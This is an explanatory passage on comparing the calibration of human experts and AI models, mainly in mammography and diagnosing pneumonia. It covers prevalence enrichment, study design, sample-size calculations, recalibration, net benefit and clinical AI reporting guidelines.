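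Comparing the observed cancer rate with a category's official range avoids any conversion, as with the brain hemorrhage specialists' ranges, but it requires many cases. *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women* reports cancer rates of 17.5% for 4A, 70.0% for 4B and 86.7% for 4C. The researchers call these broadly consistent with the official ranges, although the first two are well above them. In 4A, seven of only 40 lesions were cancers. If the true rate were 10%, the top of the official range, chance would produce at least seven about one time in ten. Chance is a weaker explanation for 4B, where 21 of 30 lesions were cancers. A true rate of 50%, the top of that range, would produce at least that many about 2% of the time.

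Wide bands also make errors hard to detect. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites follow-up data in which about 0.39% of category 3 findings proved to be cancer within two years. That fits "up to 2%", but so would a rate five times as high. The category also affects what happens next. Category 3 normally leads to another look in six months, and category 4 to a biopsy (taking a tissue sample). A radiologist who wants a biopsy as a precaution may therefore choose 4A for a finding that he or she privately gives a 1% chance of being cancer.

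### Case sets with far more cancer than the clinic

Even a radiologist who gave exact, calibrated probabilities in the clinic could look badly calibrated in a study, because disease is far more common in studies. In the screening trial, 0.8% of the women with dense breasts had cancer, so 300 randomly chosen mammograms would include only two or three cancers. Researchers therefore use enrichment, adding cancers until they make up a large share of the cases, often about half.

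Bayes' rule shows how much enrichment changes the right answer. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of patients with cancer, and let $L$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is in patients with cancer than in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cancer given the finding is $P(\text{finding}\mid\text{cancer})\,\pi$ divided by the overall frequency of the finding. The probability of no cancer has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it and leaves

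$$\frac{p}{1-p}=L\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose cancer is 2% of cases in the clinic, and a finding there warrants a probability of 20%. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 after the finding and 0.02/0.98 = 1/49 before it, so $L$ is 0.25 × 49 = 12.25. In a study where half the cases are cancers, the odds before the finding are 1, so the odds after it are 12.25. The probability is

$$\frac{12.25}{1+12.25}\approx0.92$$

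A radiologist who gives 20%, as they would in the clinic, now looks underconfident by 72 points. An algorithm tuned on the study's cases gives 92% and looks perfectly calibrated, although both estimates draw on the same information from the image. The correction that turns 20% into 92% also turns the 4A band of 2% to 10% into roughly 50% to 84%, and the 4B band into 84% to 98%.

The algorithm has the opposite problem when it moves to the clinic. *Prevalence Scaling*, a study of computer-aided breast diagnosis, gives the general conversion. If $\kappa$ is the new odds of cancer before the finding divided by the old odds, a probability $p$ becomes

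$$p'=\frac{\kappa p}{1+(\kappa-1)p}$$

According to the study, about 3% of women having a diagnostic work-up have cancer. Rescaled to that prevalence, an algorithm output of 40% on a scale that assumes 50% prevalence becomes 2%, the BI-RADS boundary between watching a lesion and taking a biopsy. A doctor who took the 40% literally would think cancer was 20 times as likely as it was.

The conversion preserves the order of the cases, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. But it assumes that the study's cancers and healthy cases resemble those in the clinic, apart from their proportions. Gallas and colleagues tested sets in which nearly all the non-cancer mammograms had originally prompted a request for more images. The radiologists' AUROC on digital mammograms fell from 0.70–0.72 to 0.63–0.65. A suspicious shadow is weaker evidence of cancer when the healthy cases have suspicious shadows too, so $L$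 changes and correcting for prevalence isn't enough.

Many algorithms don't produce probabilities that could be corrected this way. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, point out that medical classifiers often produce scores on an arbitrary scale. A patient with a score of 90 is more likely to be ill than one with 55, but neither score is necessarily a percentage chance of disease. To get a probability, an analyst has to estimate the likelihood ratio for each score from cases with known outcomes and combine it with a prevalence.

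### Whether readers adjust to the study

The 72-point gap rests on the assumption that radiologists answer in a study as they would in the clinic. But they may notice that the study contains many cancers, or the researchers may tell them, and several experiments have examined how radiologists respond to knowing this.

Gallas and colleagues told the image readers in their study roughly what mix of cases to expect. As the share of cancers rose from 10.6% to 26.6% and 45.6%, average sensitivity on digital mammograms rose from 68% to 72% and 75%, and specificity fell from 61% to 59% and 53%. AUROC hardly changed, so the readers became more willing to recall women but no better or worse at telling who had cancer.

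The readers adjusted in the right direction, but only slightly. Between the lowest and highest prevalence, the odds of cancer rose about sevenfold, so a radiologist who recalls everyone above a fixed probability should accept evidence one seventh as strong. Assuming the same bell-shaped scores as in the two-reader example, the shift in sensitivity and specificity corresponds to accepting evidence only about 14% weaker. Full adjustment would have meant recalling almost every woman, which may be why no reader adjusted fully. Because the adjustment was incomplete, recall decisions in a study are a poor guide to the probabilities that readers have in mind.

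Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a larger change in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. Cancer made up about 1% of the cases during that time, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole change.

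Other experiments kept the images the same and changed only what the readers expected. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, radiologists who expected more abnormal images looked at each one for longer, but their accuracy on ROC analysis didn't change significantly. This is consistent with the other results, because a reader can become much more willing to call an image abnormal while staying on the same ROC curve. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) tested 33 radiologists on 47 chest X-rays and found that they overcalled when they expected more abnormal images.

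There is less evidence about stated confidence, which calibration requires. *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior* reports that average confidence ratings on normal images rose significantly in one of three groups when readers expected more disease. Feedback may also matter. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 experiment on recognizing abnormal blood cells, both experts and novices adapted to the actual prevalence only when they received feedback on their answers.

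Readers therefore seem to adjust partly, by an amount that depends on what they know about the study. An analyst can't correct their answers with Bayes' rule without knowing the prevalence each reader had in mind. For the finding in the example, a calibrated radiologist might say anything from 20% to 92%.

Study conditions can also affect accuracy. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine radiologists' original clinical decisions with their later readings of the same mammograms in an experiment. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. A comparison with AI in a laboratory may therefore understate how well radiologists perform at work.

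### What recent comparisons measured

Few mammography studies measure human readers and AI on the same scale. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists 14 studies that report an AUROC for an algorithm, but only three of them also report one for the human readers. The AI's AUROC was higher in two of those three, by 0.026 and 0.06, and lower in the third, by 0.10.

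A 2025 comparison on children's abdominal X-rays shows why each reader's results are worth publishing separately. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested an algorithm and three radiologists on detecting a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI had a sensitivity and a specificity of 81.7%. The radiologists' yes-or-no readings had an overall sensitivity of 49.7% and specificity of 77.1%, both significantly lower. But their individual specificities were 55%, 87.2% and 89%, so two of the three did better than the AI on this measure, and the third brought the overall figure below the AI's.

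Averaging doesn't explain the difference in sensitivity. If the AI's cutoff were raised until its specificity matched the best radiologist's 89%, a typical ROC curve through its published point would still give a sensitivity of about 72%, compared with just under 51% for that radiologist. The AI was better at detecting the condition on these images. We don't know how well calibrated the AI or the radiologists were, because yes-or-no answers don't show how confident each answer was.

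*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, reports an AUROC of 0.93 for the AI, 0.90 for consultant radiologists, and 0.84 to 0.85 for residents. It describes the AI as significantly better than the consultants, but the reported difference of 0.02 (interval −0.01 to 0.05, p = 0.21) is not statistically significant. The AI's lead over the residents is better supported. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show who was better calibrated.

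Some researchers collect numbers that look like probabilities. In a mammography study described in a conference abstract, *Research Presentation Session*, nine radiologists gave malignancy scores from 0 to 100 for 319 patients, of whom 159 had cancer. The AI's AUROC was 0.911 and the radiologists' average was 0.801, with intervals that don't overlap. An ECE computed from the radiologists' binned scores would mean little unless they had understood the scores as probabilities for this particular set of patients. Because about half the patients had cancer, calibrated scores would average about 50, but a radiologist thinking of an ordinary screening clinic would average far less. Gallas and colleagues, who used a similar scale, state that their scores were meant only to rank patients, not to represent an actual probability.

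*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, a 2023 comparison of AI and radiologists on chest X-rays and mammograms, calibrated only the AI. The researchers took the median of the radiologists' category scores for each case, but they calibrated each AI model separately and then averaged the models' probabilities. Calibrating the models before averaging changes how much each one influences the average, so it can change the order of the cases and therefore the AUROC that the study compares with the radiologists'.

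## How to design a valid comparison

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by making a few decisions before collecting any forecasts. Suppose a hospital wants to compare how well its emergency doctors and a language model estimate the chance that a patient has pneumonia.

The hospital must first decide what it wants to find out. It might ask whose probabilities match the outcomes better (calibration), who is better at telling which patients are ill (discrimination), or whose estimates would lead to better treatment. Deciding this first prevents the researcher from picking whichever measure gives the more exciting result afterwards. *Algorithm Versus Expert* compared a statistical model with surgeons at predicting whether patients would improve after carpal tunnel surgery. The researchers treated calibration as the most important outcome, because badly calibrated estimates can mislead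 patients about their chances. They also assessed discrimination and accuracy, each with its own test.

The AI system and the human experts should give probabilities for the same event, in this case that the patient has pneumonia. They shouldn't each rate their own diagnosis, the way participants in *ConfidenceBench* rated their own answers.

### The same cases, information and timing

The doctors and the model should both judge every patient, using the same records at the same stage of treatment. If the doctors examine patients in person and the model reads only the chart, the study compares two ways of working and can't show which judges the same evidence better.

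Researchers often leave such conditions out of their reports. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on AI benchmarks and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

Timing is hardest to control in forecasting. Events can take months to resolve, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues show how easily the answers to such questions leak. They restricted a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to January to September 2024, and still got a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a researcher in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100, a model that knows the question has resolved can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

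The safest design is to ask the AI system and the human experts about events that haven't happened yet, with the same deadline. If the AI system can search the web, it may find human forecasts of the same events, so the researcher should either block those forecasts or show them to both.

### When the same format is unfair

AI systems and human experts should also answer in the same format, but a shared format may put one side at a disadvantage. The scale that worked best for models in Dai and Wang's tests may not suit people. For example, doctors who rarely use percentages could look badly calibrated only because the scale is unfamiliar.

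Testing several formats on both sides shows whether this matters. Here are some invented calibration errors (ECE), assuming enough cases to make chance negligible.

| Format | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage from 0 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Seven categories, each labeled with a probability | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A study that used only percentages would find the model slightly better calibrated, while one that used only categories would find the doctors much better calibrated. If each side uses its best format, the doctors win by 0.03. Because the result depends on the format, the researcher should report all four scores, one for each side in each format. If the doctors had won in both formats, the objection that the format handicapped one side would be much weaker.

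Doctors may remember a patient they have already judged, so the researcher should randomly assign one format to each pairing of doctor and patient. The model can answer in every format, using a separate conversation for each. To compare each side's best format, the researcher should choose the formats on pilot cases and test them on new ones, because the best of several results is partly luck. The two sides also need similar amounts of preparation. If a developer tries 50 prompts on the model and the doctors get one untested questionnaire, the study favors the model.

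### Individuals, groups and raw reports

A claim about a typical doctor needs individual doctors' scores, while a claim about a panel needs the score of its combined forecast. The same distinction applies to single runs of a model and forecasts combined across runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running a model several times on each question to reduce noise. In one of its examples, a second run cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, but extra runs can never cut it by more than two thirds because the choice of questions also adds noise.

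To learn how well a single run performs, the researcher should score each run and average the scores. Averaging the probabilities first would instead measure how well the runs perform as a group. Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behavior under study.

The researcher should save every answer exactly as the expert or model gave it, and decide in advance how to treat refusals and missing answers. The main score should be an ordinary Brier or log score of the raw probabilities, and the researcher should also report calibration and discrimination separately. Converted, recalibrated or rescaled versions can follow if they are clearly labeled.

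### Which data support which claims

Many analysts have to work with data that someone else collected, which limits what they can claim.

| Data available | Claim the data can support |
|---|---|
| Probabilities from both sides for the same events and cases | Which side is better calibrated, discriminates better or is more accurate overall |
| Probabilities from one side and ordinal ratings from the other, on the same cases | Which side discriminates better |
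| Yes-or-no decisions from one side and scores from the other, on the same cases | Which side detects more cases at the same false-positive rate |
| Each side's confidence in its own answers | How well each side's confidence matches its own accuracy |
| Probabilities from both sides, with an expert panel's estimates instead of outcomes | Which side is closer to the panel |
| Raw forecasts from one side and recalibrated or combined forecasts from the other | Which finished set of forecasts is better |
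| Forecasts on different sets of questions | Which side is more accurate, if a stated linking assumption has passed a test |

The linking assumption in the last row might be that an older model forecast equally well in 2024 and 2026. An analyst can test such a link on forecasters who answered both sets of questions by hiding one forecaster's scores on the second set, predicting them from the other forecasters' results, and checking the prediction against the real scores. If the predictions are typically off by 0.02, the link can't support a claim about a gap of 0.017. The test is less convincing for human experts if none of them answered both sets. A link between Brier scores also supports only claims about accuracy, because it doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

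### Paired differences and sample size

When both sides judge the same cases, the researcher should subtract one side's squared error from the other's on each case and analyze the differences. If the $n$ differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Pairing usually makes the interval narrower, because both sides tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose each side's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The differences then have a standard deviation of

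$$\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2-2\times0.5\times0.2\times0.2}=0.2$$

For an interval of plus or minus 0.02, the study needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.2}{0.02}\right)^2\approx384$$

independent cases. If the doctors and the model had judged different patients, each side would have needed about 768.

The standard deviation depends on how similar the two sides' forecasts are, so the researcher should estimate it from a pilot study. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065, which is small because the two largely agreed. With that value, 41 independent questions would be enough for the same precision.

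An interval of plus or minus 0.02 is still too wide to detect a true difference of 0.02 reliably. Chance will put the observed difference below 0.02 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.2^2}{0.02^2}\approx784$$

cases. Showing that the two sides are practically equal can take even more. If the hospital decides that differences below 0.02 don't matter, the whole interval has to lie between −0.02 and 0.02. With 384 cases, this would require an observed difference of exactly zero. With four times as many cases, any observed difference up to 0.01 would do.

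These numbers apply to the Brier score, and calibration needs its own interval. The analyst can use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing cases at random with replacement, keeping both sides' forecasts for each case together, and recalculating the difference in calibration. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Average overconfidence or the calibration slope works better here than ECE, because chance inflates ECE in the original sample and again in every resample.

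A full calibration curve needs many more cases. Estimating how often events happen at a forecast of 50%, to within five percentage points, takes

$$\frac{1.96^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.05^2}\approx384$$

cases at that forecast alone. A study large enough to compare Brier scores may therefore be far too small to compare calibration at each level of confidence.

### Related cases and repeated readers

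These calculations assume independent cases. Suppose eight doctors each judge 48 patients, which makes 384 judgments. If some doctors are much better than others, the study is only a sample of eight doctors. When the true gap between a doctor and the model varies among doctors with a standard deviation of 0.05, an interval of plus or minus 0.02 for doctors in general needs at least

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times0.05}{0.02}\right)^2\approx24$$

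doctors, however many patients each one judges.

A study needs more questions when some of them are related. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so a study that would otherwise need 384 questions needs 960. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

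Researchers often ignore such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

When results are correlated within groups, the usual remedy is to resample whole groups, such as all the questions about one election. If every doctor judges every patient, the analyst should resample both doctors and patients. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, handles paired and grouped results.

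Resampling can't help when almost all the questions depend on one event. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a forecaster could have assumed that one candidate would win and answered every political question accordingly. As Paleka and colleagues point out, this gives a better chance of topping the leaderboard than giving honest probabilities does, and the top performer among many models may rank first because of such overconfidence. They recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one election can't decide the result.

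The researcher can also test the analysis on a comparison with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. If the analysis finds a clear difference between such samples more often than its stated error rate, its intervals are too narrow.

### Recalibrating both sides

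A hospital may also want to know how useful the doctors' and the model's estimates would be after correction. The researcher can divide the patients into five groups, fit one correction for the doctors and one for the model on four groups, and apply both to the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every patient corrected estimates that don't depend on that patient's outcome. Both corrections should use the same method and the same number of cases. For forecasts, the researcher should fit the corrections on earlier questions and test them on later ones.

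The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, says that no participant should appear in both the training and the evaluation data. Related cases should also stay in the same group, or the correction may be fitted to near-copies of the cases used to evaluate it.

Suppose doctors estimate a 95% chance of pneumonia for half of the patients and 5% for the other half, but the actual rates are 80% and 20%. The model divides the patients into two different halves and estimates 77% for one and 23% for the other, which are exactly the actual rates. With many patients, the results are as follows.

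| | Raw ECE | Raw Brier | Recalibrated ECE | Recalibrated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Model | 0 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.177 |

The model is better calibrated and has the better raw Brier score, but the doctors have the better Brier score after recalibration. Their estimates separated ill patients from healthy ones more effectively, and recalibration removed the overconfidence that had worsened their raw score.

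The recalibrated scores measure how informative the estimates are to someone who has learned how to read them. They no longer measure the original calibration, because the correction replaced the doctors' 95% with 80%. A patient who hears "95%" from one of these doctors needs to know the raw result.

### When decisions matter more than probabilities

Doctors often need to know only whether a patient's risk is high enough to treat. Net benefit measures the quality of such decisions. Let $p_t$ be the threshold, the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile. For $N$ patients, the formula, which *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* uses to assess its models, is

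$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The doctors treat 80 of them and 200 healthy patients, while a software alert would lead to treatment for 90 of them and 270 healthy patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit is 0.058 for the doctors and 0.060 for the software. At 20%, each false positive counts as one quarter of a true positive, and the net benefit is 0.030 for the doctors and 0.023 for the software. The software finds 10 more cases but leads to 70 more unnecessary treatments, so it is better only if missing a case is more than seven times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

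Net benefit is therefore more useful than a calibration score when the hospital has a particular decision to make and can say roughly where the threshold lies. It also works when the doctors give only yes-or-no decisions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that poor calibration lowers net benefit. But it does so only if it moves patients across the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, estimating a patient's risk at 90% instead of 60% doesn't change the decision.

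The main objection to using net benefit in calibration studies is that a doctor who says 90% when the risk is 60% can get the same net benefit as one who says 60%. A patient deciding whether to have surgery needs to know the correct risk.

The threshold is also open to dispute. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* calls for researchers to set thresholds in advance and state how they value each outcome. Otherwise they could pick a threshold that favors the side they prefer. A single threshold may not suit every patient, since treatment is riskier for some than for others. The Brier score requires no choice of threshold because it weights all thresholds equally. If a false alarm carries a loss of $t$ and a missed case a loss of $1-t$, the Brier score is twice the average loss over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. But a threshold of 90% then counts as much as one of 10%, which makes little sense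 for most decisions about antibiotics.

Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is. A study in which half the patients are ill gives the wrong net benefit for a clinic where 2% are, unless the analyst reweights the results.

### What reporting guidelines require

Current reporting guidelines for clinical AI cover only parts of this procedure. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to specify how they measured performance and give calibration as one example. They recommend a calibration plot with a smooth curve. They also ask researchers to justify the sample size, report confidence intervals, and describe any recalibration. But none of their 27 main items covers a comparison with human experts.

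In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) adapt the TRIPOD guideline to language models. They ask researchers to report how they compared the model with humans, what the model's output was before and after processing, and, for classification and outcome prediction, how they determined any probabilities. Their checklist has no item on calibration.

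*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in an older guideline. Researchers who follow the STARD-AI checklist report the reasons for their cutoffs, the methods they used to compare accuracy, and whether the disease is as common in the data as among the intended patients. The checklist doesn't mention calibration or human comparators.

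A study could follow all three guidelines without stating which response scale the doctors used or how the researchers converted their ratings, because no item specifically covers either. Kim and Kang's checklist covers the equivalent details for a model's confidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, comes closer to covering these details for humans. It calls for the number of human participants and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

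Reviewers can judge a comparison's risk of bias with QUADAS-C, a tool for studies that compare two or more tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, the tool covers comparisons between models and clinicians. Reviewers use it to check whether the model and the clinicians judged the same patients or researchers randomly divided the patients between them, and whether each judged them without seeing the other's judgments.
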